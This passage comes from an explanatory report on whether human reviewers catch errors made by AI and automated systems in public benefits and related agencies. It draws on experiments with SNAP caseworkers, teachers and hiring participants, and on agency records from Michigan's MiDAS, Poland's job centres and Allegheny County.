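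MiDAS treated any discrepancy as possible fraud and gave people ten days to respond. It also averaged their income instead of reading individual paychecks, which can make someone who stopped working in March and claimed benefits in April look as if she was still earning when she claimed. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud cases and found that 93% involved no fraud. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public.

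Appeals help only people who notice the mistake and can pursue it. Suppose half of the invented agency's 500 errors deny households money they are owed, and one in ten of those households appeals. A hearing officer then sees 25 cases, and the other 225 households go without the money. Those who do appeal often have no lawyer, and hearing officers frequently defer to the system's result, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban. Households that got too much have little reason to appeal and may learn of the error only when the agency asks for the money back.

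Every agency needs an appeals process, but it shouldn't be the first time anyone reads the file.

### Why confident errors skip review

In some designs, a person reviews only the outputs whose AI confidence score falls below a threshold set by the agency. This saves time if the model's scores are low when it is wrong. But when the extraction tool wrongly records $620 as weekly pay, the number on the pay stub may be legible, and the score could well be high.

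In the default set-up of Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the 64% of outputs that skipped review under the 0.99 threshold were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so the scores were somewhat useful for identifying accurate outputs. But these figures imply that about 126 of the 365 wrong labels skipped review. If the invented agency's tool behaved the same way, about 170 of its 500 errors would skip review, so even perfect reviewers could not catch them.

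When the model was told to reason step by step, the scores were close to 1 for almost every output, right or wrong, so nearly all the wrong labels went unreviewed. The way Yorke's software recorded scores may partly explain this. An agency still has to test its own scores, because a rule that seems sensible can select almost no outputs for review.

Another approach is to run the model in several ways and send people only the cases where the results differ. In Yorke's data, all eight set-ups agreed on 908 of 1,199 questions, but for 191 of those they agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, because a question can fit more than one topic. But all eight set-ups used the same model, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

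Yorke tested one task with a 2024 model and no real reviewers. Newer models may produce more useful scores. With any model, an agency can protect itself by also sending reviewers a random sample of the high-scoring cases. At the invented agency, reviewing 100 of these a month would take about eight hours at five minutes each. The agency should also avoid using the score to decide whether a reviewer sees a denial. The Tiger Team's guide offers a better basis for automatic approvals because it separates definite evidence from a model's estimate. A government record that proves someone's age is safer grounds for skipping review than a language model's score of 0.99.

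### Oversight beyond the single case

Someone reviewing a single file can't fix a flaw in the system itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (the lawyer who sued over Arkansas's home-care algorithm) give the example of a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each decision by hand, but it would be better for someone with more authority to fix the system. Their report, from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, proposes oversight from the time an agency first considers AI until it retires the system.

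The report would give benefit recipients formal powers. They could join a body that approves or rejects uses of AI, or that can at least demand information from the agency and its contractors, who generally don't have to answer questions from the public. Members would need help with technical documents, and more than the usual 30 days to comment on a system that took years to build. The agency would pay them and not count the money against their eligibility for benefits.

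Inside the agency, managers would track when and how staff overrule the AI. A sudden fall in the override rate calls for an investigation. If the invented agency's rate dropped from 4% to 1%, the tool might have improved, or reviewers might have fallen behind and started approving everything. Managers would also add staff as the caseload grows and keep a manual process ready in case the tool fails. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to count these costs before they adopt AI, because oversight will probably use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

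Their boldest suggestion is that agencies consider presuming that people qualify when a lack of timely oversight delays decisions. This moves the burden of understaffing from applicants to the agency, which can do something about it. But if 100 households are waiting and 70 turn out not to qualify, the agency will have paid all 70. In SNAP, these payments could raise the state's error rate, and the households might have to repay them. The idea is easier to defend when people already have coverage and would lose it during the delay, or when the agency can promise not to reclaim the money.

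These proposals draw on earlier research, a workshop and experience of challenging benefits systems in court. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research hasn't yet established which forms of oversight work in benefits agencies. Even so, the case for involving recipients is strong when staff can't see an error, such as a chatbot answer that persuades someone not to apply.

### Choosing a design

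An agency can use different designs for different decisions, and most should. This procedure starts with the harm a mistake could do and leaves the choice of software until later:

1. List every AI output that can affect a household, including chatbot answers, matched records and summaries. For each one, write down what happens if it is wrong and who would notice.
2. Require a person to check the documents before any denial, reduction or termination. The law may already require a person to make the decision.
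3. Take a few hundred errors from past audits and sort them by whether the case file reveals them. If most are visible, flags are worth testing. If most involve income that nobody reported, reviewers' time is better spent on interviews and high-risk cases.
4. Time staff on real cases and multiply by the number expected in the busiest month. If there aren't enough hours, reduce what the AI does. Don't shorten the reviews.
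5. Identify the cases that will skip review, and have staff check a random sample of them every month. Include denials if nobody reviews them beforehand.
6. Test the tool on past cases before it affects anyone. Chohlas-Wood suggests comparing its flags with independent human assessments, then running a pilot to measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve them. The pilot should also track delays and requests for extra documents.
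7. Decide what happens if reviewers fall behind. Staff might switch off the tool, hold proposed terminations or move people from other work. Choose a limit, such as three days' backlog, that triggers the response.

Suppose the invented agency follows these steps for SNAP. Its audits show that 400 of 500 errors are visible in the file, so it tests flags and finds them accurate enough to use. Caseworkers still make every decision. A second worker opens the documents for all 1,500 possible denials and reductions, which takes 375 hours a month. Reviewers spend another 33 hours on flags. Auditors spend 150 hours fully re-examining 50 randomly chosen decisions, half of them denials.

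The total is 558 hours, or about three and a half full-time staff. Giving all 10,000 cases a five-minute check would take 833 hours, and five minutes might not be enough to find the dates on the cashier's pay stubs. The plan depends on the second worker catching mistakes that the first missed. The agency can't assume this will happen, because people in experiments have often accepted wrong advice from a machine. If the pilot shows that reviewers correct only half the real errors they see, the agency should find out why before it buys a tool to find more errors for them to review.

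## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which pieces of advice are wrong, so they can count how many of the errors people catch. Experiments are somewhat unrealistic, because participants usually work for less than an hour, no family loses its benefits if they are wrong, and the AI makes far more mistakes than an agency would accept. The experiment closest to a benefits office tested caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP.

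### SNAP questions with right and wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles an online test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers chose topics that often cause errors in SNAP audits, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer.

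The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were writing it, but the researchers had selected it beforehand, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

Caseworkers without advice got 49% of the questions right. They averaged 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. The typical question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

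Those averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers looked separately at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show:

| Questions | Right without advice | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

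The last column shows how often caseworkers caught the chatbot's errors, and 18.5% is lower than the 20–25% expected from guessing. The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, although there were only four of these questions. Caseworkers answered them correctly three-quarters of the time without the chatbot, so most presumably knew the rule, but they were right less than a third of the time when the chatbot was wrong.

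Part of the reason may be that caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

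### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, caseworkers' accuracy began to improve more slowly than the chatbot's. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau."

A simple formula explains much of this. Let *a* be the chatbot's accuracy, *k* the share of correct suggestions that lead to a correct answer, and *c* the catch rate:

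accuracy of the caseworker with the chatbot = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

For the 35 questions in the table, *k* is 0.729 and *c* is 0.185. Caseworkers would therefore answer about 65% of questions correctly with a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, and 73% with a perfect one. Each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds only about half a point to caseworker accuracy (0.729 − 0.185 = 0.544), so caseworkers fall further behind the chatbot as it improves, even if their habits never change. The measured results flattened more than the formula predicts at high chatbot accuracy, but only 17 caseworkers used chatbots in the 80–93% range, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

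The same figures show why advice can help on average and still do harm. Out of 100 such questions, a chatbot with 85% accuracy would add about 30 correct answers where its advice was right and lose about 3 where it was wrong. That is a net gain, but the clients affected by those 3 wrong answers would have received correct guidance without the chatbot.

Gosciak and colleagues think staff not using good advice is a much larger problem than staff accepting bad advice, and they attribute it to a lack of trust. They are probably right about average accuracy. But an agency can't simply tell staff to trust the tool more, because people who can't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones would then accept more of both.

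State eligibility workers might do better than these caseworkers. They receive more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programs, whereas only 4% of the participants called themselves very familiar with the material. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, and chose the most plausible wrong suggestions available. Caseworkers who can consult the policy manual and who see less plausible errors should catch more of them. On the other hand, real questions don't come with a short list of answers. The pilot chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions but 76% on open-ended versions of a sample of them.

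About 37% of participants failed a question testing whether they were paying attention. The researchers kept them in the analysis because real caseworkers get distracted too, and the results were similar without them.

### Checking a figure against its source

The reviewer of the cashier's application needs to compare a figure with the document it came from, more than recall a rule. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested this skill with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to accept it or mark it as incorrect.

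In fact, the researchers had written the wrong figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. The first three tables tested whether early impressions mattered, so only the other seven counted toward the score. Four of those seven had wrong figures. The catch rate depended heavily on the type of mistake:

| Mistake in the experiment | Catch rate | A comparable mistake in a benefits file |
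|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure, such as confused digits | 82% | $620 entered as $680 |
| Correct figure taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Last year's wages entered as this year's |
| Figure that breaks the rules about what to count | 31% | A travel reimbursement counted as wages |

The weekly-pay mistake falls somewhere between the last two rows, since the digits match the pay stub but the pay period is wrong.

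Missing knowledge can also make people reject correct outputs. One table had a correct figure, but participants needed to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why it was correct. Only 21% accepted it, a false override rate of 79%.

Beck and colleagues found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The skeptics also made more false overrides, but were more accurate overall. These attitudes were measured a week earlier, in a survey that fewer than half of the participants took. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that explain the result. The finding is therefore not enough reason for an agency to select reviewers for their skepticism of AI.

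Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so a manager couldn't have used time alone to tell which cases had made reviewers suspicious.

These catch rates come from very few tables, so an unusually hard table could account for some of the difference between types of mistake. The participants also weren't specialists. Because everyone saw AI suggestions, the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made reading the tables unaided.

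### Teachers and an unfair grade

In another experiment, Greek teachers had all the information they needed to correct a grade but only partly corrected it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers one student's exercise, which had five answers and had already been graded 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which answers were right and which were wrong.

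Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 it had been given was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the grade came from a human colleague or from an AI system, then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

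| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

With the harsh grade, teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague. After adjusting for differences such as the teachers' age and subject, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the human label. Without adjustment, the difference was about 14%.

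The AI label had no clear effect when the grade was lenient. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

In benefits work, a harsh mistake is an underpayment or a wrongful denial. If caseworkers behaved like these teachers, labeling a proposal "AI-generated" would make them less likely to restore money that a family should get. This is far from certain, because the teachers graded one exercise in a survey and no student received the result. Caseworkers also have rules and error-rate targets that may make them more or less likely to correct these mistakes.

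The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. Some of the intervals for these groups overlap, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, the results give an agency no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will make the best reviewers.

### Bias that a single case can't reveal

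Reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at a single file. For example, if a risk model too often sends applicants with Spanish surnames to the top of the queue, each reviewer sees only an ordinary case with a high score. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in hiring and lending.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favored one group.

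For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

Rating the AI's recommendations as poor didn't reliably keep participants from being influenced by them. Participants who did so were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the non-White candidates.

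The researchers set the level of the milder bias by testing real language models. In an earlier study, such models favored résumés with White-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington, where both studies took place.

The 90% figure is easy to misread. It is the share of rounds in which most of the chosen candidates came from the favored group. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls the participants recruiters, but they were members of the public whom the researchers found online. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, a participant could reasonably use the AI to break a tie. No single choice among those four was a mistake, and the harm appears only when the choices are added up.

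Professionals with money at stake followed the AI much less closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

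Some professionals decided alone. Others saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which AI it came from and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning had little visible effect. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a 2024 conference that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, regardless of its bias. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the advice half the time. Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI advice, professionals somewhat favored women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

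The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, so the study isn't an example of people blindly obeying a machine. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. This comparison probably overstates how well the AI performs, because the researchers trained it on data from the same pool of applicants and didn't test it on a separate group.

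Differences between the tasks may explain why the hiring participants in Washington's study seemed to follow the AI so readily while the European professionals seemed to resist it. The résumés in Washington's study were equally good, so participants had little besides the AI to guide them. The applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had their own reasons for choosing one over another. A benefits reviewer may likewise defer to the AI more when she has a vague risk score than when she has a full case file.

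Experiments on public-sector decisions also suggest that people don't defer to algorithms by default. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People were willing to overrule an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, and they deferred to it no more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence.

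The third experiment used civil servants and did not show selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, selective adherence may return as memories of the scandal fade. So far, the evidence for it comes from the participants who weren't civil servants.

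### Why people accept a wrong suggestion

The term "automation bias" describes what people do but doesn't explain why. A reviewer may approve the cashier's wrong income because the number she saw first shaped her judgment, because she doesn't know the rule, or because she thinks the tool is responsible for the result. These causes call for different responses, but the experiments can only partly separate them.

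Anchoring, the pull of a first number, doesn't depend on AI. Teachers who thought the harsh 5 came from a colleague were still 1.38 points from the fair grade, and the AI label added 0.20 to 0.30 points to that gap. Anchoring probably accounts for some of the 1.38, but nobody graded the exercise without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much. The Dutch studies also found that people treated an algorithm's advice much like an expert's. An agency that replaced its AI proposals with a colleague's preliminary decisions might therefore still have much of the same problem.

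Lack of knowledge clearly mattered in the greenhouse gas experiment, where reviewers caught 82% of mistyped figures and 31% of mistakes about the rules. But knowledge isn't enough on its own. The teachers missed errors even with a list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Most unaided SNAP caseworkers could answer the easy questions, yet wrong advice still led many caseworkers to answer them incorrectly. More training would help with mistakes that reviewers can't recognize, but perhaps much less with those they would have spotted on their own.

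Effort matters less, at least in a short task. When Beck and colleagues made participants type the correct value after rejecting a figure, participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

It is hardest to tell whether people feel less responsible when a machine has already given an answer. After teachers had graded, Goulas and colleagues asked them how able and how responsible they considered the source of the original grade. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap.

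The researchers conclude that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both scenarios. Some teachers may also have formed their opinion of the AI to justify a grade they had already given. To show whether accountability changes how often reviewers catch errors, an experiment would have to vary who is accountable, for example by telling only some reviewers that they must defend their decisions.

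Interviews with 13 of the European professionals suggest that responsibility to an employer also matters. Participants saw themselves as representing the company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when they thought the guidelines were unfair. They also wanted clearer instructions about when to override the AI. A caseworker whose agency praises fast approvals could understand a mistake and still doubt that she is supposed to stop and fix it.

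### When errors are rare

The invented agency's tool is wrong in 5% of cases. More than half of the scored figures in the greenhouse gas experiment were wrong, as was every grade the teachers saw. Agency reviewers would therefore see errors much less often than the participants did, which could lower the catch rate considerably.

Part of the reason is the difference in error rates. A reviewer might suspect an error in 80% of wrong cases and 10% of correct ones. In an experiment where four of every seven outputs are wrong, her suspicions would be right 91% of the time, so it makes sense for her to act on them. At the invented agency, she would suspect about 400 of the 500 wrong proposals each month, but also about 950 of the 9,500 correct ones, so her suspicions would be right only 30% of the time.

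If the reviewer changed every proposal she found suspicious, she would fix 400 errors but make 950 false overrides, while ignoring her suspicions would fix nothing. The sensible response is to open the documents and check, but seven out of ten checks would find no error, and after a few weeks she may well stop checking.

Experiments on visual search have found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered screen, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. Reading a case file is different because a reviewer can take her time and follow a checklist. The result still makes it risky to assume that reviewers will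 catch as large a share of errors in ordinary work as they do in a test with many errors.

The recent AI experiments provide only weak evidence on this point. The SNAP caseworkers followed advice about equally often whether the chatbot made many mistakes or few. In the greenhouse gas study, whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to later answers. Participants in both studies had little time to learn how often the AI failed, so neither study shows what happens to someone who has approved correct proposals for six months.

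### Average accuracy, caught errors and the AI alone

"Does human review work?" combines three separate questions. An agency may want to know whether AI advice makes its staff more accurate on average, whether staff catch the AI's mistakes, or whether staff and AI together do better than the AI alone. The same experiment can give a different answer to each:

| Experiment | Did advice raise average accuracy? | Did people catch wrong advice? | Did people with AI beat the AI alone? |
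|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP caseworkers | Yes, from 49% to 70% across all chatbots | Rarely: 18.5% | No, once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate |
| Greenhouse gas figures | Unknown, because everyone had advice | 31% to 82%, depending on the mistake | Yes, but the AI was right on only 3 of 7 tables |
| Greek teachers | Unknown, because everyone had advice | In part: with the AI label, they closed a little under half of the 3-point error | Yes, because the suggested grade was always wrong |
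| European professionals | No, going by their earnings | Not measured for individual choices | No: most would have earned more by following the AI |

Choosing candidates with equal qualifications has no correct answer, so the Washington hiring study can't settle any of these questions.

Earlier research supports the mixed results in the last column. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. Many of the experiments used older systems, but newer, more accurate AI makes it harder for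 a reviewer to improve on the result.

The reason is that an accurate tool gives reviewers few errors to fix and many correct outputs to spoil. Reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

catch rate × (1 − *a*) > false override rate × *a*

where *a* is again the AI's accuracy, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. At 95% accuracy, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate. The invented agency passes easily, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of about 1% (100 of 9,500). If its reviewers caught only 31% of the errors, as in the greenhouse gas study's hardest category, they would have to spoil fewer than 1.6% of the correct proposals to do any good.

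The SNAP caseworkers would fail this test with almost any useful chatbot. On the 35 questions, they caught 18.5% of the wrong suggestions but gave wrong answers after 27.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, they would do better than the chatbot alone only if it were right less than about 41% of the time.

That doesn't mean an agency should remove the reviewer, even where the law would allow it. The formula counts every wrong decision equally, but the harm can be very unequal. A reviewer who reverses a wrongful denial may spare a family months without food, while a false override might cost the state $60. An agency could reasonably accept several false overrides to prevent one wrongful denial, as long as it counts the two separately.

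## What agency records show about human review

Agency records cover real cases handled by staff with full caseloads, which experiments rarely offer. But they miss many errors, because an agency usually learns that an output was wrong only when someone appeals or an auditor reopens the file, whereas a researcher who plants mistakes knows which outputs are wrong. Most of the figures also have more than one plausible explanation.

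### What an override rate can hide

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because software can count how often reviewers change a proposal. It depends on three things the agency usually doesn't know: the tool's accuracy (*a*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*).

override rate = (1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *f*

Very different agencies can therefore have the same rate. Each of these decides 10,000 cases a month, and each has an override rate of 4%:

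| Agency | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals that reviewers correct | Correct proposals that reviewers spoil | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, perfect reviewers | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| The invented agency | 500 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 300 | 100 | 1,800 |

A manager who saw only the 4% couldn't tell which of these agencies she was running. She would have to measure the catch rate directly, for example by planting known errors in the cases reviewers check.

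Some overrides are mistakes. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found a dozen improper overrides of claims software that led to more than $67,000 in wrongful disability payments and medical costs, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*. If an agency counted every override as a caught error, it would wrongly include these twelve.

Comparing cases that people reviewed with cases that software decided alone is also risky, because agencies rarely assign cases at random. Suppose an agency sends its hardest cases to reviewers, who get 10% of them wrong, and leaves the easy ones to software, which gets 2% wrong. In the agency's records, the reviewers' error rate would be five times the software's, even if the software would have got 20% of the hard cases wrong, twice the reviewers' rate.

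### MiDAS and its investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to identify fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. Many of its errors came from averaging wages over a 13-week quarter. A worker who earned $5,200 in January and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 every week of the quarter, so a truthful claim for February would look false.

MiDAS also had a fault when importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

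In some cases the computer made the fraud finding by itself. In others it started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases from both groups in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

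| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share it later reversed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These figures are better than the widely quoted 93%, which comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The usual figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people also needs some care, because it matches the number of people whose cases the agency said it was reviewing in May 2017, and the agency upheld some of those findings. By August, the agency put the number of people involved at 49,910.

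Adding an investigator may have cut the error rate in half, but the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. For instance, people who missed the ten-day deadline to respond may have been more likely to get a computer-only decision, and their files would have contained less evidence in their favor.

The review also left out people whom investigators cleared, because the 22,589 cases it covered had all ended in a penalty. Michigan's published figures therefore don show what share of the computer's errors investigators caught. Suppose the computer refers 100 people, 70 of them innocent, and investigators clear 50 of the innocent ones. Of the 50 people they penalize, 20 are innocent, so a later review reverses 40% of the findings. If instead only 40 of the 100 are innocent and investigators clear nobody, the later review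 still reverses 40%. Investigators caught 71% of the errors in the first example and none in the second.

Nor does a reversal always mean that the investigator misread the file. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement:

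- In 72%, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do.
- In 15%, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, information had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.
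- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

In about 95% of these reversals, the second reviewer was working with a different rule or more information than the first. That doesn't excuse all the original decisions, since an investigator could have phoned the claimant the first time. Some reversals cleared people only of fraud. In most of the cases the agency reversed across the whole review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat.

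The records show that an investigator's involvement didn't make a fraud finding reliable. Investigators had handled roughly 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew. The averaging cases suggest one reason. In those cases, an investigator who correctly applied the agency's own rule would have confirmed a false accusation, however carefully they checked.

In August 2015 the agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases, and trained staff have made the findings since then. Administrative law judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016. That figure covers disputes of every kind, and people often bring new facts to a hearing, so it isn't an error rate for the staff. Michigan's current SNAP tool is a separate system.

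The agency corrected many people's findings late. In 2017 it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Plaintiffs in a class action accused it of wrongfully taking paychecks and tax refunds. The state announced a settlement in October 2022, about seven years after the suit began and after two rulings from the state's highest court, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also relied on averaged income, and it removed human checks that used to come between a data mismatch and a demand for repayment.

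### Why Polish counselors changed so few results

In 2014, Poland's job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a counselor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third group, which had no access to most training and employment programs and no right to appeal.

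Counselors could overrule the software but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half (49.3%) had done so at least once, so ignorance of the option doesn't explain the low rate.

The tool probably wasn't accurate enough to explain it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to the scoring method in court. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, examined the method and found unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model. They couldn't calculate what share of results were wrong because the score was supposed to measure a person's "employment potential", and no record exists of anyone's true potential to check it against.

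The better explanation is that overruling the software was harder and riskier than accepting its result. A counselor who changed a result had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a highlighted message warned her that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, but it lists lack of time as the main reason they accepted the software's results.

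The counselors had little time for each person. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people per counselor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counselor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

In a 2019 survey, staff at 190 job centers reported what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did about half the time, 24% usually left it alone, and 9% always left it alone. So a third of the staff mostly let results stand that they believed were wrong. This isn't automation bias, since they had noticed the problem. Training them to spot more errors would have done little good unless the agency also made it easier to act on what they found.

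Survey respondents may remember their own conduct too kindly, so the true share could be higher. But the 0.58% appears to come from the system's first months, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later.

The override rate also leaves out decisions that counselors made before the software calculated a score. The official list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One counselor said she would tick "too much competition" for a homeless client whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third group whatever the score. A counselor who picks answers to get a certain result has overruled the software in practice, but the system records that the counselor accepted its result. Something similar could happen in a benefits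 office if a caseworker adjusts an income figure before the tool proposes a decision.

Poland withdrew the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use.

### Allegheny County's wrong scores

The strongest evidence that staff can resist wrong outputs comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to be reported again or removed from home. If the score for removal risk was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

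A fault in the live system sometimes turned facts about a family into zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterward and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

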